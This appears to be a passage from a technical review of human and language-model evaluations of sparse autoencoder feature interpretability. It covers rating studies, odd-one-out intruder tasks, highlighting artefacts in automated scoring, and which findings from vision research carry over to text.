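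In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with SAE experience rated how plausible an automated system's interpretations of 40 features were, without seeing each other's ratings or the system's scores. Their ratings differed by at most one point for 92.5% of the features. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84. When they assigned categories instead of ratings, they agreed on 70% of the features, with a kappa of 0.58.

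| Study | Raters | What they rated | What they saw | What they did not know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 1 author | 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons | Examples from the full range, promoted tokens | Whether it was a feature or a neuron | Median of 12 out of 14 for features, 0 for neurons |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (Gated) | 5 and 7 experts | 150 and 192 features | Standard dashboard | SAE type, layer, usually part of model | Gated ahead by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 2 |
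| Rajamanoharan and colleagues (JumpReLU) | 5 people | Features from 81 SAEs, 405 ratings | Examples from the full range, summary statistics | SAE type | Similar ratings for three designs |
| Kissane and colleagues | 2 authors, together | 30 features from each of 14 SAEs | Top 20 examples, weaker examples, contributing tokens | No blinding reported | 80% interpretable in GPT-2 small |
| Marks and colleagues | Machine-learning researchers | Random and influential features and neurons | Shaded passages, tokens affected by the unit | No blinding reported | 53 to 82 out of 100 for features, 30 to 36 for neurons |
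| *From Input to Output* | 2 researchers | Interpretations of 40 features | Interpretations of inputs, outputs and function | Each other's ratings, system's scores | Weighted kappa of 0.84 |
| *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* | 5 doctoral students | Usability of a dashboard tool | Snippets, classifier statistics, box for testing text | Not applicable | 79 out of 100 |

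High agreement does not make an interpretation correct. Two readers who see the same misleading examples will often make the same mistake.

None of these rating studies mixed random directions in with the features, so we don't know how raters would have scored them. Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of their model with shuffled weights. They found many features that fired on a single token and could not make much sense of the rest, but they knew which model the features came from. The JumpReLU study included a random SAE only in its automated test, in which a language model predicted activations from written explanations. The random SAE scored much worse than the trained SAEs, but clearly above zero. *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* also reports higher automated scores for learned features than for random directions. Human raters may well score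 learned features higher too, but we don't know by how much.

### What a rating measures

Under Bricken and colleagues' scoring rules, a wrong interpretation could score well above the cut-off of 8. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", a reader who thinks it responds to "stop" in any context could be fully confident (3 points), find that every highlighted token fits (5 points) and consider the interpretation very specific (3 points). That adds up to 11 points before the promoted tokens are considered.

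The mistake goes unnoticed because the reader checks the interpretation against the same examples that suggested it. Examples from the full activation range make the check harder to pass, but the feature fired on all of them. The raters in the Gated and JumpReLU studies also wrote explanations, which someone could have tested on new texts, but the published comparisons use only the "yes", "maybe" and "no" answers. Two raters could both choose "yes" for a feature and have incompatible explanations in mind. A few studies ask people for predictions. In *C²R* (2026), for example, three annotators predicted activations for 30 features.

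Kissane and colleagues did more than rate the interpretability of one feature in a small two-layer model. The feature fires on a token if "board" came right after that token earlier in the text, so after "blackboard" it fires on the next "black". A reader of the top examples might think it fires whenever the model expects "board". To test this, the researchers wrote a sentence about a student who ran her fingernails on a "chalk", where "board" is the obvious next token. The feature did not fire, but it did when they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. A rater who believed either explanation would have called the feature interpretable, and only the test showed which explanation was right.

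Blinded ratings can still show that people find the dashboards from one set of features clearer than those from another, which helps when choosing an SAE to explore. But a dashboard can be clear just because its feature is simple. A feature that fires on a single token has a very clear dashboard, and SAEs trained on random networks have many such features. An SAE could therefore get better ratings by learning simpler features, even if they revealed less about the model.

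### Why researchers still use ratings

A rating study is easy to set up because it needs only a dashboard and a question. A prediction experiment also needs new texts with known activations and enough trials to distinguish knowledge from guessing. Still, Bricken and colleagues called their rating method labour-intensive and gave this as the reason for their small sample. An automated pipeline in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) explained and scored 540 features for about $50, the same amount each doctoral student in the usability pilot received for two hours.

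A stronger argument is that people can notice things nobody thought to test. Bricken and colleagues examined three features that fired on base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. One preferred letters and another preferred digits, but the third had no obvious rule. Then they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When they decoded the top examples for all three features, only the third feature's contained ordinary text. In a forced choice between two base64 strings, participants would probably have guessed, and the experimenter would have recorded a low score without learning why.

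An open-ended reading can also correct a label that is too narrow. In *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a language model labelled one feature as the dollar sign, although the feature's top activations included "£" and "€". According to the post, a label covering other currency symbols would probably have scored better.

The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from an experiment that used people's readings of dashboards to change a model. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They then read the dashboards of the features that most affected its answers and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy rose from 62% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87% to 54%. They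 could not do the same with neurons, because they could not tell what the neurons responded to.

So people can read dashboards well enough to improve a model. The task didn't require precise readings, though, because the readers only had to separate gender from profession. Someone who thought a feature fired on all female names, when it fired on "she" and "her", would still have switched off the right feature.

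## Can people tell which texts activate a feature from examples alone?

People can do this for many features, at least when the texts they have to reject are about something else. In the closest text counterpart to the vision experiments, participants picked which of five short passages did not activate a feature. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the participants had designed the study themselves, and their software's word highlighting may have revealed some answers.

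### The odd word out

The task comes from research on topic models, programs that look for groups of words that often occur together in a collection of documents. Each group, called a topic, has no name, so researchers used to decide what it was about by reading its most probable words, much as people now read feature dashboards. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether such topics make sense to people.

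Each set of words contained the five most probable words in a topic and an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but common in another. Most people who see "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" pick "apple". With "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire", they can only guess, with a one in six chance of being right. Eight Mechanical Turk workers judged each set, and a topic's score was the share of them who found the intruder.

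One topic from a collection of New York Times articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, but it was one of the topic's top words. A mostly coherent topic can therefore score worse than a random list, because one stray word leads people to the same wrong answer. The same can happen with text examples if a feature fires on one passage that looks unlike the others.

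Chang and colleagues found that topic models that were better at predicting unseen documents tended to get lower scores from people, so a model's statistical quality didn't indicate whether people could understand it. They removed proper nouns because early participants had needed too much general knowledge to succeed, and they told participants to attend to the meanings of words and ignore grammar and spelling. That instruction wouldn't work for language-model features, since many of them depend on grammar or spelling.

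### The odd passage out

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) used an odd-one-out task to test SAE features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. On each trial, a participant saw five 32-token passages, four that activated a feature and one that did not. In the paper's illustration, units of measurement activate the feature, as in "2000 kg of steel" and "10 tons of wheat", and the odd one out is about a dog walking.

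Double angle brackets marked the active tokens in the four genuine passages. The intruder came from passages that activated other features. It had no active tokens, so the software bracketed random ones, matching the average number of active tokens in the genuine passages, rounded down.

Paulo and Belrose used no written feature labels, because they wanted to measure the feature rather than the quality of a description. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating texts, even if the person can't put the pattern into words.

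In each trial, the software drew the four genuine passages from a single activation decile, which it chose at random and did not reveal. The test therefore covers weak activations as well as the strong ones at the top of a dashboard. The software also mixed the features so that participants rarely saw the same one several times in a row and had less chance to learn from earlier trials.

The 64% is an average over 105 features, most of which had 10 to 20 trials. Accuracy was 78% in the highest deciles and up to 20 points lower in the lowest, which was still clearly above chance. Participants scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30%, close to guessing, on one in seven. Accuracy on the features with the best overall scores stayed above 75% even in the low deciles, so their weak activations apparently fit the same pattern as their strong ones.

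Scores for single features are imprecise. Someone who would be right 64% of the time in the long run will often score anywhere between about 50% and 75% on 15 trials. The overall average is more stable. An earlier version of the study, Paulo and Belrose (2025), covered 56 features, with an average score of 65%.

The larger uncertainty is about the participants, who were the researchers themselves. They had read a great many SAE examples and knew how the software built each trial. Expertise made no significant difference in the first vision experiment, but it could matter more for text, where one passage may be computer code and the next a chemistry abstract. The experience with proper nouns in topic models also suggests this.

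The intruders were also easy to reject because they weren't chosen to resemble the genuine passages. Someone who wrongly thinks the "don't stop" feature fires on every "stop" would still reject a passage about cheese, so these scores are an upper bound on how well people would do with near misses.

### Comparing 64% with 92%

It is tempting to set the 64% beside the 92% from the first vision experiment, but guessing is right one time in five in one task and one time in two in the other. A simple correction is

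(p − g) / (1 − g)

where p is the share of correct answers and g is the share that guessing would produce. The result is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

| Task | Correct | Guessing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, first vision experiment | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Photographs, nine networks | about 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Passages, highest deciles | 78% | 20% | 0.73 |
| Passages, all deciles | 64% | 20% | 0.55 |

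The formula assumes that a participant either knows the answer or guesses at random. The standard model in psychophysics assumes that each example gives a noisy impression of how well it fits, and that the participant chooses the example with the strongest or weakest impression. With four genuine passages, there are four chances for one to look wrong by accident, so a participant of the same ability gets fewer answers right with five options than with two. Under this model, someone who scores 78% with five passages would score about 92% with two, and someone who scores 64% would score about 85%. So for strong activations, accuracy on text is lower than in the original vision result when corrected with the formula, but level with it when corrected with the standard model.

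These are rough conversions of averages over very different features, and the tasks differ in other ways that no correction can remove. Participants in the vision experiment saw up to 18 reference images, sorted into strong and weak, before choosing between two new ones. The intruder task is harder because participants have to work out the pattern from five passages without knowing which one is the exception. But the brackets show them where to look, whereas the photographs had no marks.

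The examples also differ in strength. The strong photographs came from the top 110 of 50,000, or about 0.2%. If a feature is active in 3% of all passages, its top decile is a similar share, the strongest 0.3%. The other nine deciles lower the text average and have no counterpart in the first vision experiment. The units differ as well, since the vision units were ordinary channels and the text units were features trained to be sparse. Even identical corrected scores could not show whether passages explain features as well as photographs explain channels.

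### When all five passages activate the feature

Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which the intruder activated the feature but came from a different activation decile than the other four examples. If a feature is simply on or off and has one meaning, its strong and weak examples should look alike, and nobody should pick out the intruder more often than chance, which is 20%. If the feature measures the degree of something, distant deciles should be easier to tell apart than neighbouring ones, and it shouldn't matter whether the intruder activates the feature more or less strongly than the others.

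The participant here was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, which judged 3,700 features. It did best, with 51% correct, when four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder came from the lowest. When the intruder was instead a strong passage among four weak ones, the model found it only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

A likely reason is that the strong passage seems to belong because it shows the pattern most clearly, so the model rejects one of the vaguer weak passages, as in the "taxis" error. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features cannot both be on-or-off and have only one meaning. The 51% also suggests that a feature's strongest examples often look different from its weakest ones, which is a problem for anyone who reads only the top of a dashboard. However, no human has taken this version of the test.

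### Predictions from written explanations

Of two smaller studies, one compared people with a language model and the other tested the explanations that people wrote, so neither measured how well people understand features.

*C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) used human annotators to check whether GPT-5-mini was a reasonable judge of features from Gemma 2 2B. Three people recruited at a university, none of them interpretability researchers, each worked through 30 features. For each feature, they read highlighted examples, summarized the feature in a sentence of at most 30 words, and then marked which of 15 new passages would activate it, for a total of 450 predictions per person. This is close to what a dashboard reader has to do.

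The headline figure, 97.3%, is the share of predictions on which the annotators agreed with GPT-5-mini, not the share they got right. GPT-5-mini was right about 92% of the time on larger samples of features from the same two kinds of SAE. If it was equally accurate on these 30 features, the annotators' accuracy was between about 89% and 95%.

Even that would be less impressive than it sounds, because many of the new passages are easy to reject. In Jin and colleagues' printed example, the feature fires on words for round shapes, and nine of the 15 passages contain no such word. Anyone who answered "none of them" would agree with a careful judge on at least those nine. One of the remaining passages mentions the eleventh "round" of a racing season, which is a much better test because the word fits but its meaning doesn't. The annotators' scores for each feature correlated with the model's at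 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators, so the annotators and the model agreed less well on which features were hard.

In the other study, by Parkhamchuk and Payne, interpretability experts wrote explanations for 27 Gemma features using Neuronpedia, where they could test their own sentences and turn features up or down. Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the explanations to predict activations. According to the study's summary, the experts' explanations scored 58%, compared with 82% for those of an AI agent that ran similar investigations and 84% for those from EleutherAI's standard pipeline.

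Those figures come from two different measures. The 58% is from one test, detection, in which the model predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. The 82% and 84% are averages over three tests.

| Who wrote the explanation | Detection | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58% | 68% |
| AI agent | 81% | 82% |
| Standard pipeline | 85% | 84% |

The experts come last on both measures, which shows that Claude Haiku 4.5 had trouble applying what they wrote. It does not show that they understood the features less well, because nobody asked them to make predictions themselves. For one feature, the pipeline's explanation was just "so far", and detection accuracy was 97.5%. The experts had noticed that the feature also fires in "thus far" and "to date", but their more complete explanation scored 59%. For another feature, they explained that it predicts a word related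 to applications, which scored 55%, while a description of the input text scored 85.5%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that the experts' explanations were better by the standards they had set, which included covering edge cases and effects on the output. They also found that a simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the one with the highest score beat both automated methods. A person might make better use of a careful, qualified explanation than the model did, or might find it equally confusing. No person used the explanations to make predictions in the study, so we can't tell which from its results.

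### Scoring without reading

The language-model scores in these studies depend on software that selects passages, crops them and highlights tokens. If the software treats active and inactive passages differently, a participant could answer correctly without understanding the feature. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found this problem in widely used public data.

Chen examined fuzzing, a test in which a language model is given a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label. Neuronpedia stores the results of many such tests. The main sample covers 500 random features from GPT-2 small and 1,001 runs, each typically with 20 passages that activate the feature and five that don't. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive ones rejected, so guessing gives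 0.5. The language models scored 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969.

The number of marked tokens reveals whether a passage is active because the software uses two different definitions of an active token. In an active passage, it marks only the tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In an inactive passage, it marks random tokens, basing the number on a count of every token that was active at all in the active passages. Suppose a feature typically fires on four tokens per passage, but only two of them reach the 30% level. Active passages will have about two marks and inactive ones four, so a rule can reject any passage with four marks. On average, there were 1.9 marks in active passages and 3.6 in inactive ones. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, however, describes the test as highlighting the same proportion of tokens in both.

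The rule that scored 0.969 requires the number of marks in the inactive passages as an input. Chen also tested a version without this input, assuming instead that the largest number of marks in a run belongs to the inactive passages. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, this version scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. It was not clearly better than the language models on a small set of runs for Gemma 2 2B.

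Cropping provides another clue. The stored GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the feature's strongest activation, so the ninth token is the peak in 91% of the active ones. A rule that accepts a passage whenever the ninth token is marked scored 0.979. The score is this high partly because the software resets its random numbers and so marks the same few positions in inactive passages, rarely the ninth. With freshly drawn positions, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would no longer be clear. The clue almost disappears for the Gemma runs, whose passages are 127 tokens long and can have their peak anywhere.

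The stored results do not include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. The reconstruction is convincing because it also reproduced the order of the passages, which depends on the same random numbers as the marks, in all 2,030 stored runs that Chen checked.

None of this proves that the language models used the clues. To test this, Chen copied marks from active passages onto the inactive ones, which reduced both rules to chance. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models behind the stored results, changed by only 0.001. Another of those models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the centre was unmarked. Gemini may have been using the position of the marks, or those passages may have been harder, although Llama's rate on the same passages fell by only about four points.

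Published comparisons between SAEs may therefore still hold. Chen could retest only one pair with a published difference, and removing the clues changed the gap by 0.004, compared with a published gap of 0.03. This evidence is weak because Llama did not reproduce the published order even with the clues in place. Another test found no sign that the clues change which features score highest, but it was not very sensitive. A score such as 0.84 does not prove that a label is good, because a rule that never sees the label can score higher.

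Language models can still use a feature's label to estimate its activations when the passages are cut at random positions. Chen cut new passages this way and asked Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to estimate the activation at each token. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it was given the right label, and 0.01 when it was given a different feature's label.

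### Could the brackets give away the intruder?

The intruder task also puts brackets around random tokens in one passage and around active tokens in the others. Chen did not test this, but a study of proteins shows that it can cause serious problems. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied the task to a model that predicts the shapes of proteins from their amino acid chains, which researchers write as strings of letters. Each trial had four windows of 33 amino acids on which a feature fired, and one intruder.

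The windows were centred on the feature's peak. If the software had matched the number of marks but placed the intruder's at random, the four genuine windows would have had a mark in the middle and the intruder usually would not. Jedryszek and Crook calculated that a rule based only on the marks' positions would then have identified the intruder 80% of the time, well above the 64% that people scored on text. They instead copied the intruder's marks from another genuine window for the same feature, which reduced the rule's accuracy to 20.4%, almost exactly chance.

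The text study may not have had this problem. The version of EleutherAI's software that Chen examined does not centre passages by default, and without centring, the middle token is not a clue. A second clue could remain, because real activations often fall on neighbouring tokens, as when a feature fires on "over the moon", while three random tokens rarely form a phrase. In the GPT-2 fuzzing data, a rule that accepted a passage if its marks formed one unbroken block scored 0.924. Random brackets also tend to land on commas and words like "of", and participants in the text study knew that the intruder's brackets were random.

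The human results suggest that such layout clues cannot explain the whole score. Participants were close to guessing on one feature in seven, and they did worse on weak activations than on strong ones, even though the software placed the brackets the same way throughout. If participants had relied on layout alone, their accuracy should have depended much less on the content. The clues could still have added several points to the average, but nobody has measured how many.

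Random brackets also make it hard to use near misses. For the feature that requires "don't" or "won't" before "stop", the intruder might be "please stop shouting". If the brackets happen to surround "shouting", a participant can reject the passage because the wrong word is marked, without considering what comes before "stop". To test whether participants know which words must come before "stop", the brackets would have to surround "stop" in all five passages.

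The protein study gives some indication of what would happen. In 150 trials, the most common marked amino acid was the same in the intruder as in the genuine windows, so the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to use the surrounding sequence to find the intruder. It was right in 15% of these trials, no better than guessing, compared with 35% of the other trials for the same features. Over all trials, a simple rule that compared the marked amino acids scored slightly higher than the model. Jedryszek and Crook note that their instructions told the model to start from the identity of the amino acid, which probably made it rely more on that identity. Language models are also trained on far more English than protein sequences, so the judge might do better with "stop".

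### Can language models replace human participants?

At 20 seconds per trial, a person would need more than 11 days without a break to judge 5,000 features ten times each, so researchers have good reason to give the task to a language model. The main support for doing so comes from Paulo and Belrose, who gave people and models the same kind of trial. They compared people's scores with the models' scores for each feature, and also with scores from other automated tests.

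| Source of the score | Correlation with people's intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, intruder task | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, intruder task | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B, intruder task | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, intruder task | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, intruder task | 0.52 |
| Small model that measures how similar passages are | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing with a written label | 0.77 |
| Detection with a written label | 0.48 |

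For comparison, two people's scores on 40 features had a correlation of 0.87, though this is a rough benchmark because each feature had only three to five trials. On the same features, Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. A good language model therefore ranks features by difficulty much as a second researcher would. The small 8B model does not, and it found the intruder only 27% of the time.

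Although the rankings were similar, people mostly scored higher than the models, so a model's accuracy would underestimate theirs. Paulo and Belrose welcomed this because it suggested that the models weren't relying on convoluted patterns that people couldn't see. But they used models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are much stronger. A current model could well find the intruder where people can't, and its score would then be poor evidence of whether a person can understand the feature. The comparison needs to be repeated with each new generation of models.

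The similarity model in the table measures only whether a new passage is closer to the active examples or to the inactive ones, without interpreting the feature. Its scores correlate with people's about as well as Llama 3.1 70B's do, but only after training on similar tasks. Without that training, the correlation was only 0.42. In vision, a program that compared images also reproduced much of the pattern in people's scores. Both results suggest that success on these tasks depends mostly on matching, which a machine can do without sharing a person's understanding or mistakes.

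Details of the test setup can also distort a model's score. Jedryszek and Crook's judge scored 17% on 20 features with known meanings when limited to 16 tokens of output, and 97% when allowed 512. It was also right more often when the intruder came last in the list (40%) than when it came first (28%). Shuffling the order prevents this position effect from favouring particular features, but too low an output limit could make a clear feature look meaningless.

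A language model can reasonably replace people for ranking many features on the intruder task, provided that researchers check it against people and copy the intruder's highlights from genuine examples. Using a model to estimate how well people would handle near misses or identify the word that causes an activation has much less support, because nobody has compared people and models on those tasks with text. A model also processes all 32 tokens of every passage, while a tired person may look only at the highlighted words.

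## Which findings from vision are likely to hold for text examples?

Of nine findings from the vision experiments, four will probably hold for text, four may or may not, and one probably won't. Few people have taken prediction tests with text, so several of these judgments rely on experiments in which language models wrote or applied the labels.

| Finding with images | Text counterpart | Verdict |
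|---|---|---|
| Example images help people predict activation | Passages help people tell active from inactive texts | Likely |
| Accuracy falls when the queries are less extreme | Accuracy falls in the lower activation deciles | Likely |
| Several examples beat one | Several passages beat one | Likely |
| Weakly activating images add information | Near misses add information | Likely |
| Lay people do as well as experts | General readers do as well as specialists | Uncertain, and doubtful for code, mathematics and foreign languages |
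| Hand-picked units are little easier than random ones | Showcase features are little easier than random ones | Unlikely |
| Examples help little in predicting the effect of an intervention | Passages help little in predicting the effect of an edit | Uncertain |
| Larger models are no easier to read | Features from larger models are no easier to read | Uncertain |
| Confident answers are more often right | The same | Uncertain, and doubtful for near misses |

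A finding from vision should hold for text if it comes from how people draw conclusions from a few extreme cases. For example, someone who has seen only a unit's strongest examples has to guess what the weaker ones look like, whether they are pictures or sentences. A finding is in doubt if it comes from how people see images or how a unit's activations are distributed, because text differs in both respects. The lowest-ranked photographs, for instance, were informative only because almost every photograph had a different activation, whereas most texts tie at zero.

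### Predicting activation at all

Finding what several examples have in common and checking a new case against it don't require pictures. The best direct evidence for text is that people scored 64% on the intruder task, where guessing gives 20%, although the brackets may have given away some answers. Chen avoided this problem by having Jev, the model that chooses among fixed answers, judge whether unmarked passages activated a feature. Over 50 features, Jev scored 0.80 when given the feature's own label and 0.50, the level of guessing, when given another feature's label. Neuronpedia's labels come from activating examples, so those examples must contain information that carries over to unmarked text.

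This verdict is about the average feature, and some features will be exceptions. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked automated labels for 50 features from Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 inadequate. Seven of those labels described the input, although the feature seemed to be about the next word. A person who saw only the passages would probably make the same mistake.

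### Weaker activations

People's scores fell when Zimmermann and colleagues made the queries less extreme. Participants may have drawn too narrow a conclusion from the strongest photographs, or the weaker photographs may themselves have been harder to interpret. The first cause lies in human inference and should carry over to text, while the second depends on the unit.

The intruder task mainly measures the second. People did worse in the weaker deciles, but the four genuine passages in each trial came from the same decile, so nobody had to generalise from strong examples to weak ones. The weak passages must have been harder to match even with each other.

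Paulo and colleagues come closer to the vision design. They had a language model write some labels from top examples and others from examples across the full activation range, then tested both kinds on every activation decile. Accuracy fell towards the weaker deciles for both, but it fell further for labels based on top examples. The extra decline is the effect of having seen only top examples. Both causes therefore seem to operate in text, and their effects add up.

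The labels based on top examples had one advantage, fewer false alarms on inactive texts. A reader who has seen only the top of a dashboard will probably also miss many weak activations but rarely accept a text unrelated to the feature. For anyone who wants to know everything the feature does, the missed activations matter more than the avoided false alarms. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the activations below the top examples, which make up more than 98% of the total, often look much noisier.

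### How many examples?

A single passage has too many properties for a reader to know which one matters. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" after "don't", and 60% of its active passages happen to be advice. A reader who sees one passage has a 60% chance of seeing advice and may conclude that the feature is about advice. If the passages are a random sample of the active ones, the chance that they are all advice is

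0.6⁴ ≈ 13% for four passages, and 0.6⁹ ≈ 1% for nine

This reasoning applies equally to text and photographs, so several passages should help readers understand a feature better than one would. The gain may be larger for text, because a feature can respond to a word's spelling, meaning, grammatical role or effect on which words are likely to come next.

Most of the gain from adding examples probably comes from the first few. Paulo and colleagues varied the number of examples they gave their labelling model and tested the labels on more than 500 features. The table shows the labels' median scores on two tests. A random label scores 0.51 on both.

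| Examples shown | Detection (does the passage activate the feature?) | Fuzzing (are the right tokens marked?) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Ten examples improved detection scores over a random label by almost 90% as much as forty did. The scores depended far more on the feature than on the number of examples. With forty examples, the middle half of features scored from 0.63 to 0.85.

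The experiment used at least ten passages each time, so it doesn't compare several passages with one. It also tested a language model, but there is some reason to expect similar results from people. When Paulo and colleagues had people write labels for 100 features, the median detection score was 0.74, the same as for the model's labels. People's scores may level off sooner as passages are added, since people are unlikely to read the fortieth passage as attentively as the first.

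### Which examples?

The calculation above assumes that the passages are a random sample, but top examples are chosen for their strong activations. If advice produces the strongest activations, all nine passages may be advice, and adding the next nine from the top will not correct the mistaken impression that the feature responds only to advice. Showing more varied passages can then help more than showing a larger number.

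On average, the difference was small in Paulo and colleagues' tests. The median detection score was 0.72 for labels based on top examples and 0.74 for labels based on a random sample of active texts or on equal numbers from each decile. Labels based on top examples scored slightly higher on another test, which measured how similar a label is to the active texts. But the difference was large for some features. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect, which scored 74% on detection. A sample from the whole range also contained "buff" and "Buffy", and the resulting label scored 93%. For the feature about leftovers described earlier, the wider sample made the label much worse.

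Variety can also come from using several corpora. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a feature in Pythia-160M that received a label about biological pathogens when the examples came from ordinary text and one about computer viruses when they came from code. A language model predicted the feature's activations about equally well from either label, which suggests that the feature responds to a broader idea of viruses or infection. A reader would be much more likely to notice this with four passages from each source than with eight from only one.

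A random sample differs from the top examples in both activation strength and variety, so it's hard to tell which difference helps. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses a selection rule that targets variety. Software picks 16 of 64 candidate texts for a feature, one at a time, choosing each to differ as much as possible in its content words from those already picked. The comparison set is the 16 candidates that activate the feature most. People could be shown either set as reference examples, which would keep the number of passages constant.

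### Near misses in place of minimal activations

In the first vision experiment, people tended to do better when they also saw weakly activating images. With text, the lowest-ranked passages would be random.

The benefit of contrast does not depend on a ranking, however. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) recounts how Patrick Winston, an early AI researcher, illustrated this with toy buildings in 1970. A learner trying to work out what an arch is gains little from being told that a tower of cubes isn't one. Two pillars that touch each other under a roof are much more informative, because they differ from an arch only in lacking a gap. Similarly, for the feature that needs "don't" or "won't" before "stop", "please stop shouting" is a much more informative counterexample than a soup recipe, because it lacks only the negation.

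Researchers have used near misses mostly to test labels. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) searched for inactive sentences that resemble a feature's active ones, and found that these exposed wrong labels better than random inactive text did. Existing methods had tended to produce labels that were too broad, the error that random inactive text is least likely to reveal. Readers should also be able to use near misses to see that a label is too broad.

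Some software already gives near misses to the labelling model. EleutherAI's Delphi library has an option that puts active and inactive texts in one prompt so that the model is less likely to name something both kinds share. Delphi can also search for inactive texts that are close in meaning to the active ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne's AI agent wrote its own near misses. For a feature that seemed to be about videos, it tried sentences about music videos, which didn't activate the feature, and concluded that the feature was about recorded evidence.

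Given these results, near misses will probably help people too, but how much they help will depend on how well the experimenter chooses them. A text on the same topic can differ from the active passages in many ways, and the reader then learns only that one of those differences matters. *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming* notes that there are no general principles for constructing helpful near misses.

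### Lay readers and specialists

Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and other participants, counting people as experts if they knew about feature visualisation or at least about image networks. The finding doesn't cover knowledge of what the photographs showed, which nobody tested because almost everyone can recognise a dog or a wheel.

The finding about technical experience may well hold for text. The three annotators in the *C²R* study had no background in interpretability and still agreed with a capable language model on nearly all their predictions. However, readers may need to know the subject of the examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia's label connects with web development instructions, but the feature tracks code in Dart, a programming language, and especially names such as "package:flutter". Texts written to fit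 the label did not activate it. A reader who has never programmed would probably see only computer code, while someone who writes Dart would recognise the language immediately.

Whether this affects the score depends on the query examples. A non-programmer can easily tell Dart code from a restaurant review, but may have only punctuation to go on when comparing Dart with JavaScript. Similarly, to someone who can't read Arabic, a feature that fires only on Arabic news reports would look the same as one that fires on all Arabic text.

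Specialist knowledge could occasionally mislead a reader. Another feature in *SAEExplainer* had a label about third-person singular verbs, but it fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. A linguist might think of the grammatical category sooner than other people would, and so be more likely to make this mistake.

### Hand-picked features

Borowski and colleagues' nine hand-picked units were only slightly easier than their random ones, and the difference was not significant. This may be partly because people were right 92% of the time with photographs in that experiment, so picking units by hand could have raised the score by at most eight points.

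Text features leave much more room. People's scores on the intruder task ranged from close to guessing to above 80%, so anyone who could recognise the easiest features by eye would be choosing ones far easier than average. Some of these features are easy to recognise, because the same highlighted word appears in every passage. Parkhamchuk and Payne grouped 27 features by the share of total activation that came from the single most common token. They then took the best score that any of three kinds of explanation achieved for each feature:

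| Share from the most common token | Features | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| At least half | 5 | 92% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 89% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 79% |
| Less than 10% | 5 | 77% |

The groups are small, but the trend is consistent with clear dashboards making features easier to predict. Researchers choose clear dashboards to illustrate their ideas, so published examples such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature probably give too favourable an impression of the typical feature.

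The gap in interpretability between hand-picked and random text features may be smaller when people judge them than when language models do. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* shows eight randomly chosen features that fired on at least 80% of similar new texts, even though their labels scored 0.6 or less in an automated test. Most look interpretable on their dashboards. A random sample of features therefore contains some that people could interpret but an automated test would count as failures. Even so, the gap is probably larger for text features than it was for vision units.

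### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Example photographs helped people only a little when they had to identify which part of an image activated a unit. This is partly because strong examples tend to share many properties, and looking at them doesn't reveal which one activates the unit. The same is true of top-activating text passages.

Text examples add highlighting, which points to a few tokens that a reader can imagine replacing. Predicting the effect of an edit should be easy when the feature responds to the highlighted word itself, as many features in early layers do. But if the feature depends on an earlier word, highlighting draws attention to the wrong place, and the passage may not even include that earlier word. How often each case occurs differs between layers and models, so readers of text could do better or worse than people did with photographs.

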